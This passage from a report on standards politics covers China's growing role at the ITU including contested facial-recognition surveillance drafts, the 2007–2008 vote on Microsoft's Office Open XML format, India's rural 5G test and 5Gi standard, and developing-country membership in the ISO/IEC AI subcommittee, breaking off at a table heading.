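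Developing skilled delegates took longer. China joined ISO in 1978, but its delegates mainly went to learn until the early 2000s, when the aim shifted to contributing. Many Chinese companies, including Huawei, reportedly began by hiring experienced Western delegates to represent them. Even in 2017 and 2018, when Chinese members already dominated ITU-T's contributions, Li's institute was bringing in Chinese staff from ITU's secretariat to teach newcomers the working methods. ITU offers other developing countries much the same training, but the Chinese trainees returned to employers who wanted them to use it.

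By Exovera's count, ITU-T's Chinese membership rose from 15 in December 2012 to 95 by July 2022, while its American membership fell from 91 to 83. Most of the recent Chinese growth came from universities and Associates, which pay lower fees.

Exovera reports complaints from delegates that Chinese representatives submit many weak proposals that solve no real problem. Exovera sells analysis to American defence and intelligence agencies, so its report deserves some caution. But *Geopolitics of digital standards* describes a similar weakness in China's incentives, some of which pay for making a proposal whether or not a committee adopts it. ITU also removes the names of editors and supporting members from its finished standards, so outsiders cannot work out what portion of the 12,774 contributions ended up in one. The ITU-T totals are therefore mainly evidence of China's participation.

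China didn't get everything it wanted from standards bodies. In 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry proposed a new internet protocol, known as "New IP", to ITU-T. Critics feared central control over the network and argued that the subject belonged to the IETF, and ITU-T shelved the original proposals. China was much weaker in the IETF, where its engineers accounted for about 13 percent of document authors and 3 percent of working group chairs, against 44 and 56 percent for the United States.

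### Facial recognition

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported from leaked documents that ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and for the surveillance of cities and vehicles. One draft, summarised in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, required systems to store detected facial features, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, in a database. Its suggested uses included police checks in public places and comparing a national list of fugitives with the local population.

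The report drew attention because countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy, and some of them also buy Chinese cameras and software. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, said that African states "tend to go along with" proposals from China and the ITU because they lack the resources to write standards themselves. Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, another rights group, said the meetings had virtually no experts on human rights or data protection, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*.

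The most controversial draft, on facial recognition in visual surveillance, failed. ITU registered it in November 2017 and planned to use its faster approval procedure. Several member states objected that a text with such consequences for policy needed the traditional procedure, under which a single government can block a standard. Critics, many of them European, argued that the draft invited discrimination and that legislators should decide when to allow facial recognition. ITU switched to the traditional procedure in March 2020 and decided in April 2021 to stop work, according to the project's public record, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017).

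Opponents stopped the text with "face recognition" in its title, but most of the related work continued, and ITU-T approved some of the same functions in texts that attracted less notice. *Geopolitics of digital standards* found 33 surveillance projects led by editors from Chinese organisations in the 2017–2020 study period. By November 2021 ITU-T had approved 15 and dropped two, and 16 were still under study. One of the approved texts, ITU's *Requirements and service description for video surveillance* (2019), lists face identification among the optional functions of a surveillance system. Another describes searching large amounts of video for a person by face, clothing or build.

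China's work on surveillance standards at the ITU is the clearest case so far of a developing country writing standards that others adopt. However, there is less evidence that other countries adopted these standards than that China wrote them. The press accounts cite experts' general statements about ITU standards and don't name a country that put one of the surveillance standards into its rules. Chinese firms were supplying AI surveillance technology in 63 countries in 2019, by the Carnegie Endowment's count, and their equipment may spread its specifications abroad even if no government adopts the standards.

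### Whether smaller countries can follow

Gong and Zhang think other developing economies can apply China's experience. They recommend combining government coordination with company initiative, keeping compulsory standards to a minimum and opening the process to foreign participants from the start. Ernst et al. (2014) observed that most late-industrializing countries treat standards as a technical matter and give them little high-level support, which suggests that political attention alone could make some difference.

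The best evidence on their side is South Korea. Klotz's totals for 2000 to September 2022 put it second, well above the United States:

| Country | Organisations contributing | Contributions | Contributions per organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 78 | 16,952 | 217 |
| South Korea | 15 | 5,963 | 398 |
| United States | 132 | 4,479 | 34 |

Fifteen Korean organisations outdid 132 American ones by concentrating their work. The largest Korean contributor, the research institute ETRI, sent 46 percent of its contributions to one study group, on future networks. A country with a small budget could do the same on a smaller scale by choosing one subject and sending the same people for years. According to Asia Business Daily, the World Bank recommends Korea as a model and credits a mixture of government vision, laws, incentives and joint public and private investment.

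But South Korea is a high-income country, and one of its firms, Samsung, held more 3GPP leadership posts in 2021 than any other company. Its case shows that a country can influence telecom standards without China's population, but not that it can do so without firms or well-funded institutes, which most poorer countries lack.

The United States Studies Centre found that countries with more patents and scientific articles tend to hold more ISO and IEC posts, and that China holds fewer than its output would predict. On this view, China's influence followed its economy more than its standards policy. Sceptics can also point out that over the 25 years in which China's ISO posts multiplied seventeenfold, the share held by countries outside both China and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, grew only from 1 percent to 4.5 percent. Their share of IEC secretariats fell from 2 percent to 1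 percent.

Size alone does not give a country influence over standards either. India produced more science and engineering articles in 2022 than any country except China and the United States, yet in 2024 it ranked fifteenth in ISO leadership, with 24 posts, and held no IEC secretariat. It influenced 5G by another route, through a requirement based on conditions in its villages. Iran, with a much smaller economy, has added 149 participating seats in ISO committees since 2017, an increase the United States Studies Centre could not explain. A government can evidently fill committee seats fairly quickly if it decides to. China's record suggests that gaining a role in drafting standards takes a couple of decades longer, and that China needed companies with products to sell to do it.

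## The vote on Microsoft's document format, 2007–2008

Jamaica has one vote, as China did for WAPI despite its large market. This equality made small countries worth courting when ISO and IEC voted on Office Open XML, Microsoft's file format for text documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The case is a good test of how much influence an equal vote gives. The first count was close, both sides complained publicly, and the four national standards bodies that appealed against the final result all came from developing countries.

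### A second format for the same job

ISO already had a standard for office files, the OpenDocument Format (ODF), which IBM and Sun Microsystems backed. ODF became an ISO standard in 2006 with the support of every national body that voted. Microsoft took its own format to Ecma International, an industry consortium that publishes computing standards. Ecma published the text in December 2006 and submitted it to JTC 1's fast track the same month.

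The ISO label mattered because ODF's supporters were pressing governments to require an open format for official documents. If ODF remained the only international standard, Microsoft could lose public-sector customers. Tom Robertson, head of Microsoft's standards group, argued at a January 2008 press event covered by eWeek that customers needed things ODF lacked, such as compatibility with their older files. Opponents replied that ISO did not need two standards for one purpose, and that other companies would find Microsoft's hard to use.

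The text was about 6,000 pages long, compared with fewer than 900 for ODF. The Ecma committee that worked on it included Apple, BP, Intel, Toshiba and the British Library, and all its members came from rich countries. National standards bodies had 30 days to point out conflicts with existing standards, and 20 of them replied. The national bodies then had five months, from 3 April to 2 September 2007, to study the draft and vote, so reading all of it meant covering about 40 pages a day, including weekends.

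### The first count

The draft failed because it got only 53 percent of the participating members' votes, short of the required two-thirds, and 26 percent of all votes counted were negative, above the limit of a quarter, according to the ISO statement in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007). Of the 104 countries that could vote, 87 did, and 18 of them abstained. Of the remaining 69 votes, 18 were negative, one more than the rule allowed. Among participating members, the draft got 17 of 32 votes and needed 22.

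Developing countries cast eight of the 18 negative votes (Brazil, China, Ecuador, India, Iran, the Philippines, South Africa and Thailand) and more than 30 of the 51 votes in favour. Thirty-three countries, most of them developing, approved the draft without comment. Few can have studied all 6,000 pages and found nothing to correct, though some may have trusted Ecma's review or wanted the format their offices already used.

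Eleven of the 41 participating members were new. Computerworld New Zealand's *Critics* named them as Côte d'Ivoire, Cyprus, Ecuador, Jamaica, Lebanon, Malta, Pakistan, Trinidad and Tobago, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela. All but Cyprus, Malta and Trinidad and Tobago were low- or middle-income countries. They voted very differently from the countries that were already there:

| September 2007 | Yes | No | Abstained |
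| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 30 existing participating members | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| The 11 new participating members | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| All other countries | 34 | 3 | 9 |

The eleven could have voted without changing their status. By becoming participating members, they also had their votes counted in the tally where the draft had the least support. Without them, the draft would have had 8 of 22 votes in that tally, or 36 percent.

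### Why they joined

Andy Updegrove, a lawyer whose firm represented the consortium behind ODF, called this the most far-reaching "example of playing the system" for one company that he had seen. In *P Country Upgrades Continue* (2007), he also counted the members of SC 34, the JTC 1 subcommittee on document formats. Membership grew from 23 at the end of 2006 to 48 by the time the ballot closed, and nearly all the new members had joined since April.

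Robertson agreed that more countries were taking part and thought this was good. He said the process should not be run "behind closed doors by the old guard" of established companies, naming IBM as one of them. Microsoft's opponents also lobbied, and Venezuela's standards body later complained about large multinationals on both sides.

The best-documented inducement was in Sweden, where a local Microsoft employee sent business partners an email that appeared to promise them compensation if they joined the national committee and voted yes. Sweden had planned to approve the draft but did not cast a vote. In Microsoft's *Open XML Will Have A Ballot Resolution Meeting*, a manager called the email a mistake and denied that it proved misconduct elsewhere. The critics' evidence about developing countries was circumstantial, based on when they joined and how they voted. Ecuador also joined late,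 but it voted no.

In the weeks after the vote on Microsoft's format, most of SC 34's new members did not answer its other ballots. A ballot was valid only if at least half of the participating members answered, and on 30 September 2007 only 7 of 38 had answered the current one, according to a secretariat message in Updegrove's *OOXML Payback Time* (2007). BetaNews' *Open XML Negatively Impacting ISO Standards Body* (2007) reported that by mid-October Poland was the only new member to have voted yes or no on anything else, and that Colombia had abstained twice.

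Martin Bryan, who led one of the working groups, estimated that two-thirds of the new members and half of the whole membership ignored their duty to vote. He complained in his *Report on WG1 activity for December 2007 Meeting* (2007) that his group had to repeat ballots on standards that were otherwise ready, and that ISO was getting "standardization by corporation". China, India, Kenya and South Africa had delegates at the close of the subcommittee's plenary in Kyoto that December, but none of the eleven late joiners did, according to the attendance list of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34 (2007).

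So these eleven countries passed the test of presence in 2007 only formally. They held seats and cast votes that counted, but most seem to have had little interest in the committee's work beyond this one text.

### Five days in Geneva

The 3,500 comments that countries sent with their September votes covered just over 1,000 separate issues. Ecma wrote 1,027 responses, totaling about 1,600 pages, and national bodies had six weeks to read them before the comment meeting opened on 25 February 2008.

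Alex Brown, who chaired the ballot resolution meeting, had set out its rules in *Frequently Asked Questions regarding DIS-29500 Ballot Resolution Meeting* (2007). The room held about 120 delegates, and only countries that had voted in September could send any. There would be no further ballot on the text or revision of it. A country that found the outcome inadequate could vote no.

South Africa later calculated that the delegates had 40 hours for 1,027 responses, or less than two and a half minutes for each, and that they discussed 67 of them. Brazil and Venezuela counted 189 that the meeting dealt with in some way, mostly in blocks. Delegations voted on the other 838, or 82 percent, by filling in a form on the last day. They had approved that method by 29 votes to none, with two abstentions. Brazil later said it was the least bad method available.

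South Africa called the result a blank cheque for Ecma. Brown told Computerworld that the vote had followed ISO's rules (Lai, 2008, *ISO officials, others dispute Open XML meeting was flawed*). In its *Narrative of the ISO/IEC DIS-29500 BRM Meeting*, Microsoft was pleased that only 13 responses remained unaccepted. But South Africa observed that the delegates had modified virtually every response they discussed. Countries had picked these issues as priorities, so they probably needed more work than average. Even so, a good number of the 838 would probably have changed if there had been time to discuss them.

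Brazil did not get to present its main proposal, which was to add material on how Microsoft's older file formats map onto the new one. Brown asked the Brazilians to work on this with other delegations during the week, and they prepared it as part of an American proposal to split the standard into parts. On Friday the Americans presented their share, but Brown refused to let Brazil present the rest because time was short. The heads of ISO and IEC later denied that the meeting had failed to consider the proposal. Brazil also resented the expense of sending three people to Geneva to fill in a form that they could have completed online.

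Still, negative votes and comments did change the text. Venezuela, which had voted yes with comments in September, listed 69 comments and what had happened to each. It judged that the meeting had properly dealt with 40. The other 29 included a complaint that spreadsheets would still wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year and another about weak cryptographic methods. Measured by changes to the text, 40 out of 69 is a respectable result for a small standards body. However, the 3,500 comments contained so many duplicates that other countries had probably asked for many of the same changes.

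### The second count

On 2 April 2008, ISO and IEC announced that the draft had passed. Of the participating members' votes, 75 percent were in favour, and 14 percent of all votes were negative (ISO 2008). Linux Pro Magazine's *Microsoft's OOXML is an ISO Standard* reported 10 negative votes out of 71. If 32 participating members voted yes or no, as in September, 24 of them were in favour.

Denmark and the Czech Republic changed their votes from no to yes after Geneva, as ABC News' *Voting Continues on Microsoft's OOXML* reported. Norway did too, when its standards body overruled the majority of its technical committee. China, India, Brazil, South Africa and Iran voted no, along with Canada, according to OpenDoc Society's *News flash* (2008), a notice from supporters of the rival format. At least half of the remaining opposition therefore came from developing countries.

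The late joiners probably did not decide the result. If the nine that had voted yes did so again, Trinidad and Tobago switched from abstaining to yes as it had said it would, and Ecuador still voted no, then the draft won 14 of the other 21 participating members' votes, exactly the two-thirds it needed. It passed because existing members changed their positions, either on their own or under outside influence.

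The objectors needed 11 negative votes from participating members to block the format, and they had about eight. Any eight countries switching from yes to no would also have blocked it. More than 30 developing countries had voted yes in September, so together they had more than enough votes to do this. But nobody had organised a common position among them, while Microsoft and its rivals were lobbying country by country.

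An equal vote gave each of these countries a real say over whether the text passed, but much less say over its contents. A national body that wanted a shorter standard, or one that fitted together with ODF, could not vote for that.

### Four appeals

South Africa, Brazil, India and Venezuela appealed by the deadline of 2 June. All four complained that nobody had released the final text, although the rules required it within a month of the Geneva meeting. All but India also argued that the meeting had been too short to settle the issues. In July the heads of ISO and IEC advised their boards to take the appeals no further. Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces their paper and the four letters. The last column of the table below gives the votes of the IEC's management board on that advice, from Updegrove's *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals* (2008).

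| Country | What it asked for | Reply from the heads of ISO and IEC | To drop the appeal / against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa | A new vote on about 794 undiscussed responses, and a narrower title | Countries had voted on these under a procedure they had approved | 9 / 3 |
| Brazil | Cancel the result and start again as an ordinary project | Brazil was only an observer in JTC 1 and technically could not appeal | 8 / 4 |
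| India | More time to appeal, once the final text was out | The final text was irrelevant to the decision | 10 / 2 |
| Venezuela | Cancel the result and return to the committee-draft stage | This would require proof of serious procedural problems | 9 / 3 |

India had the right to appeal against the contents of the standard but could not use it because it had not seen the final text. The heads of ISO and IEC agreed that the text had not been released, but answered that this made no difference because countries had voted on the original draft plus the list of changes from Geneva. That was probably correct under the rules, but it required a national body to work out the result of hundreds of edits to 6,000 pages.

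They replied to several other complaints, including that countries had to analyse too much in too little time, by saying that this was for each national body to judge and that each had done so by voting. On that reasoning, the vote settled any doubts about the process leading up to it. An appeal could succeed only by showing that someone had broken a rule, and the rules left most of the disputed decisions to officials or to the meeting itself.

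The IEC board had 15 members, and three abstained on each appeal. Brazil and China were the only developing countries on it. Britain voted to hear all four appeals and Canada two of them, while China supported none. Updegrove's *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008) reprints the joint announcement of 15 August, which says only that no appeal won the two-thirds it needed on the ISO and IEC boards. ISO published the standard that November.

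### What changed afterwards

Jomar Silva, a member of the Brazilian committee, responded by urging developing countries to build their own standards institution. In September 2008, officials responsible for open-source software in Brazil, South Africa, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba and Paraguay declared that they would no longer treat ISO standards as automatically valid for government use. This threatened the uptake of ISO standards, because governments can choose which standards to use even after losing a vote. Microsoft had already announced in May that Office would read and save ODF files, so a government that preferred ODF could use it without giving up Office.

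The first changes within JTC 1 offered the appellants little. Sweden had asked for a review of the fast-track rules when it voted to drop the appeals. South Africa had proposed that a country must participate actively for a minimum period before voting on a fast-track text, but the heads of ISO and IEC set this aside as irrelevant to the appeal. In November 2008, a JTC 1 meeting in Japan resolved that multiple standards sometimes made the most sense. A group working on the rules then recommended principles for later comment meetings. These closely matched what had happened in Geneva, except that a national body could attend even if it had not voted, which was an improvement for small countries.

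SC 34 took over maintenance of the standard, which Ecma had wanted to handle itself, so objectors could at least work on later versions. Taking part again depended on being able to send people to meetings. When the responsible working group met in Copenhagen in June 2009, 5 of the 16 people present worked for Microsoft.

The adoption process that replaced the fast track in October 2026 would have suited the appellants better. A text now needs the support of two-thirds of participating members at the start, and Office Open XML fell well short of that in 2007, even with the newcomers. A text that needed so many changes would also be dropped or moved into the normal process, roughly as Brazil and Venezuela asked. But only participating members have that first vote, so a company that wants a text adopted now has more reason to find friendly governments willing to join.

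## India's rural 5G requirement

India became involved in 5G at an earlier stage than the countries that voted on Office Open XML, which had to judge a text somebody else had already written. Before the ITU had accepted any 5G technology, Indian engineers persuaded it to add a test of whether each candidate worked where masts are few and villages are far apart. The test became compulsory in 2017. The ITU approved a separate Indian 5G standard in 2020, but by late 2025 no Indian operator had used it in a commercial network.

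### Who decides what counts as 5G

ITU-R, the radio arm of the ITU, decides what each generation of mobile networks must be able to do and tests the technologies that others submit. Most of those technologies come from 3GPP, where governments have no vote, but governments can bring proposals to ITU-R in their own name.

ITU-R invited 5G submissions in March 2016, with a deadline of July 2019. According to ITU-R's *The outcome of the evaluation, consensus building and decision* (2020), a candidate had to meet minimum requirements in five settings: an indoor hotspot, a dense city, the countryside, a city full of connected devices, and a city where messages must almost never fail. Engineers check many of these requirements with computer simulations that place masts on a regular grid, scatter users across it and calculate how much data gets through.

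India had no telecom standards organisation of its own when those of Europe, the United States, South Korea, Japan and China set up 3GPP in the 1990s. The Telecommunications Standards Development Society, India (TSDSI) dates from 2014 and became a 3GPP partner in 2015, according to Abhay Karandikar, a former chairman of the society. Its members started work on the rural proposal a year later.

### Villages a few kilometres from the fibre

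The original rural test placed masts 1,732 metres apart and required service to users moving at up to 500 km/h, mainly passengers on high-speed trains. In rural India, by contrast, a government programme called BharatNet was laying optical fibre to about 250,000 village councils, and a mast beside each council's office would have to reach the surrounding villages. The country's mobile operators took up the issue through their association in August 2016, describing users about 3.5 km from the office who were mostly at home or on foot, according to TelecomTalk. Engineers named this case "low mobility large cell" (LMLC), where a cell is roughly the area one mast serves.

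Larger cells matter because the number of masts a region needs falls with the square of the distance between masts. On ITU-R's hexagonal grid, each mast serves an area of about 0.87 × d², where d is the distance to the next mast. The Indian test raised d from 1,732 to 6,000 metres, a factor of 3.46, so each mast has to serve 12 times the area.

| Layout | Distance between masts | Farthest a user can be from a mast | Area per mast | Masts per 1,000 km² |
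| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rural test | 1.73 km | 1 km | 2.6 km² | 385 |
| LMLC as adopted | 6 km | 3.5 km | 31 km² | 32 |
| LMLC in the draft of February 2017 | 8 km | 4.6 km | 55 km² | 18 |
| Cells with a 6 km radius | 10.4 km | 6 km | 94 km² | 11 |

Accounts of the Indian proposal differ on what the 6 km measures. Karandikar describes cells with a radius of about 6 km, which would reach more than 90 percent of India's villages. The rule is in ITU-R's *Guidelines for evaluation of radio interface technologies for IMT-2020* (M.2412, 2017). *Further Updates to the Working Document Towards Preliminary Draft New Report ITU-R* (2025), a paper on a later 6G draft from IAFI, an Indian member of ITU-R, reproduces the rule's wording and gives both 6,000 and 1,732 metres as distances between sites.

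A network built to the test's spacing has users at most 3.5 km from a mast, which matches the operators' original description. By Karandikar's own figures, a radius of 3 km covers 60 percent of villages. A network with the test's spacing would therefore reach perhaps two-thirds of villages from the council office, rather than nine-tenths.

### Getting the test adopted

India's government sent its first paper, *Working document towards technology aspects on low mobility rural scenario* (2016), to the responsible ITU-R working party at the end of September 2016 and followed up in February 2017 with changes to the draft evaluation guidelines. The Centre of Excellence in Wireless Technology (CEWiT), an Indian research centre, worked out the details of the scenario and ran the simulations, as its *LMLC (Low Mobility Large Cell) in IMT2020* describes. The delegation that argued for the test at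 a 2017 meeting in Canada included the telecom ministry's engineering centre, the operators' association, TSDSI, companies and academics. Several other countries backed the idea because they also had thinly populated areas.

ITU-R approved the requirements and the guidelines on 20 November 2017. In most settings, a candidate technology can choose which of several configurations to be tested on, and it needs to meet the requirement in only one. In rural areas, however, it must reach the threshold for average data rates with masts 6 km apart and also in one of the configurations with masts 1,732 metres apart, so no candidate could qualify as 5G without a result for large cells.

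India did not get everything it might have wanted. The February 2017 draft of ITU-R's *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2020 radio interface(s)* gave the spacing between masts as 8 km, and the final guidelines reduced it to 6 km. The draft also applied only one of two relevant minimums to large cells. That minimum was for "average spectral efficiency", the data that a cell carries per unit of radio spectrum, and it was set at the same level as for small rural cells. The other minimum protects the worst-served users because it applies to the speed that all but the slowest 5 percent exceed. In a large cell, the slowest 5 percent are mostly the people farthest from the mast, so a candidate technology could pass by serving nearby villages well even if it served distant ones badly.

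### What the Indian waveform does

TSDSI's members also proposed a technology that made better use of a phone's amplifier. In a large cell, the link from the phone to the mast is usually the weaker one, because a phone has a small amplifier and a small battery.

A phone sends data by changing the phase of a radio wave (the wave's position in its cycle) many thousands of times a second. The usual method in ordinary conditions, QPSK, uses four phases, so each change carries two bits. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) uses only two opposite phases. It carries half as much data, but the mast can read it from a much weaker signal. In a variant called Pi/2-BPSK, the phone also rotates the pattern by a quarter turn with each change, which avoids abrupt reversals of the wave. A filter then smooths the remaining jumps, so the signal's strength stays almost constant.

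A steady signal helps because an amplifier distorts when the signal's peaks come close to its limit, so a phone has to turn down the whole transmission if the peaks are high. TSDSI's *Updated submission of the candidate IMT-2020 technology* (2019) puts the peaks of the filtered Pi/2-BPSK signal at 1.75 decibels above the average, or about 1.5 times the average power, and those of QPSK at 5.8 decibels, or nearly four times. The same amplifier can therefore send a stronger signal on average with the Indian waveform.

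TSDSI's design let a phone transmit at 26 dBm (400 milliwatts), twice the power of the usual 23 dBm. If the signal weakens with about the fourth power of distance, as it often does over open country, doubling the power extends the range by about a fifth and the area served by about two-fifths. That is a useful gain for little money, but far less than the twelvefold difference between the two rural layouts. A network with masts 6 km apart also depends on low radio frequencies, tall masts and good antennas.

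TSDSI's members proposed the waveform for Release 15, 3GPP's first set of 5G specifications. 3GPP accepted it only as an optional feature. Phone makers could leave it out, so operators could not plan their masts assuming that customers' phones would have it.

### A separate standard

TSDSI responded by submitting its own technology, 5Gi, to the ITU at a meeting in Búzios, Brazil, in July 2019. Karandikar describes 5Gi as Release 15 with the Indian waveform and some minor changes. Building on Release 15 was sensible because a candidate had to pass in all five settings and TSDSI had improvements mainly for one. The Indian government filed a supporting paper, *Submission in support of TSDSI RIT proposal towards IMT-2020* (2019).

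Other participants objected that TSDSI had calculated its large-cell results with phones transmitting at 26 dBm, which the guidelines did not allow. TSDSI recalculated them at 23 dBm and moved the higher-power results to a supplement. India had helped write the guidelines and had changed the distance between masts in the test, but the guidelines still excluded the extra power, which provided much of the waveform's advantage.

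5Gi passed anyway. ITU-R counted only two relevant outside evaluations of it, compared with ten for 3GPP's main candidate. One came from Europe's 5G Infrastructure Association and the other from TCOE India, which gathered results from five Indian research institutions. Three of the five, IIT Madras, IIT Hyderabad and CEWiT, had led the development of the waveform, so this evaluation was hardly independent. In TCOE India's large-cell simulations, 5Gi carried about twice the required average in both directions. It also met the target for the worst-served users, although the rules did not require this for such cells.

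China and South Korea submitted technologies essentially identical to 3GPP's. The two remaining candidates, one from a European group and one from the Chinese company Nufront, needed more evaluation. 5Gi was therefore the only separate standard to succeed in the first round.

Sources give several dates for its approval. The working party agreed on the text at a meeting on 17–19 November 2020, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2020). The parent study group approved it on 23 November, and ITU (2020) announced the result on 26 November. The member states then gave formal approval, which GSA (2021), an association of mobile suppliers, welcomed on 2 February 2021.

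### The operators' objection

5Gi now had the same formal status as 3GPP's technology, and the Indian government could have made it compulsory. In *India flexes its communications muscle to pitch its own Indian version*, TelecomTV asked whether "forking" 5G in this way would benefit India enough to make up for the lost economies of scale.

Indian operators opposed 5Gi. At a consultation with the telecom ministry in 2021, Airtel said that 5Gi would lead to costly devices and delays. Jio asked the government not to impose technical requirements on phones, and the operators' association pointed out that no range of devices supported 5Gi. Samsung, which supplied Jio's 4G equipment and many of India's phones, also wanted a version that matched the global standard, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Jio and Airtel against 5Gi standard*. Operators and phone makers then told the ministry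 in a joint report that nobody had shown the practical benefits of 5Gi, and that phones built for either 5Gi or the global standard would not work on the other.

Bhaskar Ramamurthi, director of IIT Madras and the chief proponent of 5Gi, replied that phones needed only small software changes, at no extra cost. The two sides never settled whether the systems were compatible. But the operators had a good point about performance, because the public evidence for 5Gi came from simulations, most of them run by its developers.

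The operators' association had itself started the campaign for the rural test in 2016, but its position had changed less than this suggests. In 2017 it said it would next take the idea to 3GPP, because worldwide support allows large-scale manufacturing and keeps phones cheap. It wanted phones everywhere to include the Indian feature, but by 2021 it faced the prospect of phones made separately for India.

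### The merger

In December 2021, 3GPP and TSDSI agreed to merge 5Gi into the global specifications. 3GPP (2021) endorsed two formal amendments, called change requests, for Release 17. It would adopt them once TSDSI committed to using the merged specifications in India and to sending the ITU no further 5Gi updates. TSDSI made the commitment, and 3GPP approved the amendments at its next plenary, in March 2022. TSDSI (2022) announced the merger on 29 April.

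3GPP wrote that the amendments "clarified" the Pi/2-BPSK scheme already in its specifications, while TSDSI wrote that key Indian innovations had entered global wireless standards for the first time. Both descriptions can be right, since Release 15 included the modulation as an option and the amendments allowed its use with the filter. Still, two amendments are little to get in exchange for a complete standard, and India gave up the right to develop that standard further at the ITU.

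5Gi probably helped persuade 3GPP to accommodate the waveform. 3GPP had declined to make it compulsory when TSDSI's members proposed it as an ordinary contribution. It made room for the filtered version a year after 5Gi won ITU approval, when India's government could still have required 5Gi in one of the world's largest phone markets. But the manufacturers and operators in 3GPP also wanted to avoid two kinds of equipment, and India's operators' association had been asking for the standards to be merged, so the threat of a requirement may not have been decisive.

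### Whether anyone uses it

No Indian operator has deployed 5Gi as a separate standard, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenSignal*. India had nearly 400 million 5G subscriptions by the end of 2025, all on networks built to 3GPP's specifications. Vodafone Idea had shown interest in 5Gi trials, but no commercial service followed.

It is harder to establish whether networks use the merged waveform, because it would arrive as one of many features in newer phones and base stations, and operators seldom announce which ones they have switched on. There is no public record of an Indian network using it to space its masts more widely. The state-owned operator BSNL, which planned to launch 5G on Indian-made equipment in 2026, would be an obvious place to look first.

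Part of the industry also doubted that villages needed the waveform. The 3G4G Blog, written by an engineer who has worked on rural coverage, pointed out that existing cells easily reach a radius of 10 km, that the Australian operator Telstra had extended a 4G cell to 200 km, and that small cells and relays could fill the gaps cheaply. The ITU's test weakens this objection, because it measures how much data a large cell carries, and a faint signal at 200 km would not pass. Still, the objection suggests that rural areas lacked coverage more because of cost than because of missing radio technology.

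### How far changing the test worked

India first succeeded in changing the test for 5G technologies, before its own technology was under consideration. The ITU's guidelines contain a configuration that India proposed, and every developer of a 5G technology had to produce results for it. By the criteria used for the other cases, this change influenced both the text and the agenda. An AI benchmark has a similar effect when buyers or regulators rely on it, because its items determine which failures a developer has to look for.

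However, a test sets a minimum and leaves the method to the developer. 3GPP's candidates passed the rural test even though they made the Indian waveform optional. The large-cell requirement therefore did not oblige 3GPP to do what TSDSI wanted, and it is unclear whether it led 3GPP to change anything in Release 15. A stricter test, such as one with 8 km between masts and a threshold for the worst-served users, might have led to changes, so the details of the threshold mattered as much as getting a large-cell requirement accepted.

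5Gi is closer to China's TD-SCDMA, another national standard that won ITU approval but no buyers abroad. India's government, unlike China's, only encouraged operators to try its standard. That was probably better for Indian phone users, who got cheap phones and networks that work with the rest of the world's.

The waveform has outlasted 5Gi. The specifications had restricted Pi/2-BPSK to the lowest data rates, but 3GPP's work on Release 20 extends it to higher ones to improve coverage, according to *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025). That extension serves operators everywhere, and it may reflect the technique's general usefulness more than Indian influence.

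### What it took

The effort ran from 2016 to 2022. It needed university groups that could simulate a mobile network by the ITU's rules, and a standards society whose delegates attended both the ITU and 3GPP for years. The telecom ministry supported them throughout. In the first stage, an argument about village distances, backed by simulations and by countries with similar terrain, was enough to change the test, so India did not need a company like Huawei. The lack of large equipment makers hurt in the second stage, because no manufacturer stood to gain from building 5Gi.

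A smaller country with one good research group and a few allies could plausibly manage the first stage. Repeating the merger would be much harder, because few developing countries have a market large enough to make a separate standard a credible threat.

When ITU-R began drafting its guidelines for testing 6G, the editors started from the 5G text, which included the 6 km requirement. So by January 2025, India's delegates only had to keep others from removing large rural cells. Members still disagreed on whether to add a separate test for remote and thinly populated places.

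## Who takes part in the ISO and IEC committee on AI

India is also one of the more active developing countries in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018 and has grown every year since. By September 2025 it had 49 participating members, 26 observing members and more than 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). It had published 40 standards and reports and was working on 61 more, 17 of them new that year. In 2026 BSI, the British standards body, listed 45 as published, the same number as the reseller iTeh's catalogue, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*.

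Recent publications cover how to assess an AI system's effects on people, how to treat bias, and the rules for auditors who certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. Newer projects deal with reporting AI incidents, handling the risks of generative AI and testing AI systems.

### Members and attendance

More than 33 percent of the national bodies in SC 42 come from developing countries, according to the business plan, which does not define the term. The share was similar on an earlier list of 41 participating members, 13 of which were low- or middle-income countries under the World Bank's classification: Azerbaijan, China, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Egypt, India, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, the Philippines, Rwanda, Turkey, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Brazil was not on that list but was taking part in decisions by October 2024.

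One-third is a high share of developing countries for an information technology committee. The World Bank found that in the average such committee at ISO, about 86 percent of member countries are high-income and only 1.4 percent are low-income, the smallest low-income share in any sector. In food and agriculture, low-income countries make up 13 percent. The World Bank and SC 42 may count members differently, but SC 42 does seem to attract more developing countries than other information technology committees.

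Fewer countries attend the committee's meetings than hold seats on it. Singapore hosted SC 42's 17th plenary on 20–24 April 2026, the first in Southeast Asia. The organisers, the government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG, expected more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts to attend, according to their press release *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). That would be about half of the committee's 75 national bodies.

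Alongside the plenary, the hosts and the American standards body, ANSI, ran a foundational course for Southeast Asian countries. ISO held a workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. It focused on applying existing AI standards, so it was more likely to help countries use SC 42's standards than write new ones.

JTC 1, the parent committee, publishes the names of the countries at its own plenaries. The lists for three recent meetings come from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) for Singapore, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) for Chengdu and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) for São Paulo:

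| Plenary | Participating members present | Developing countries among them |
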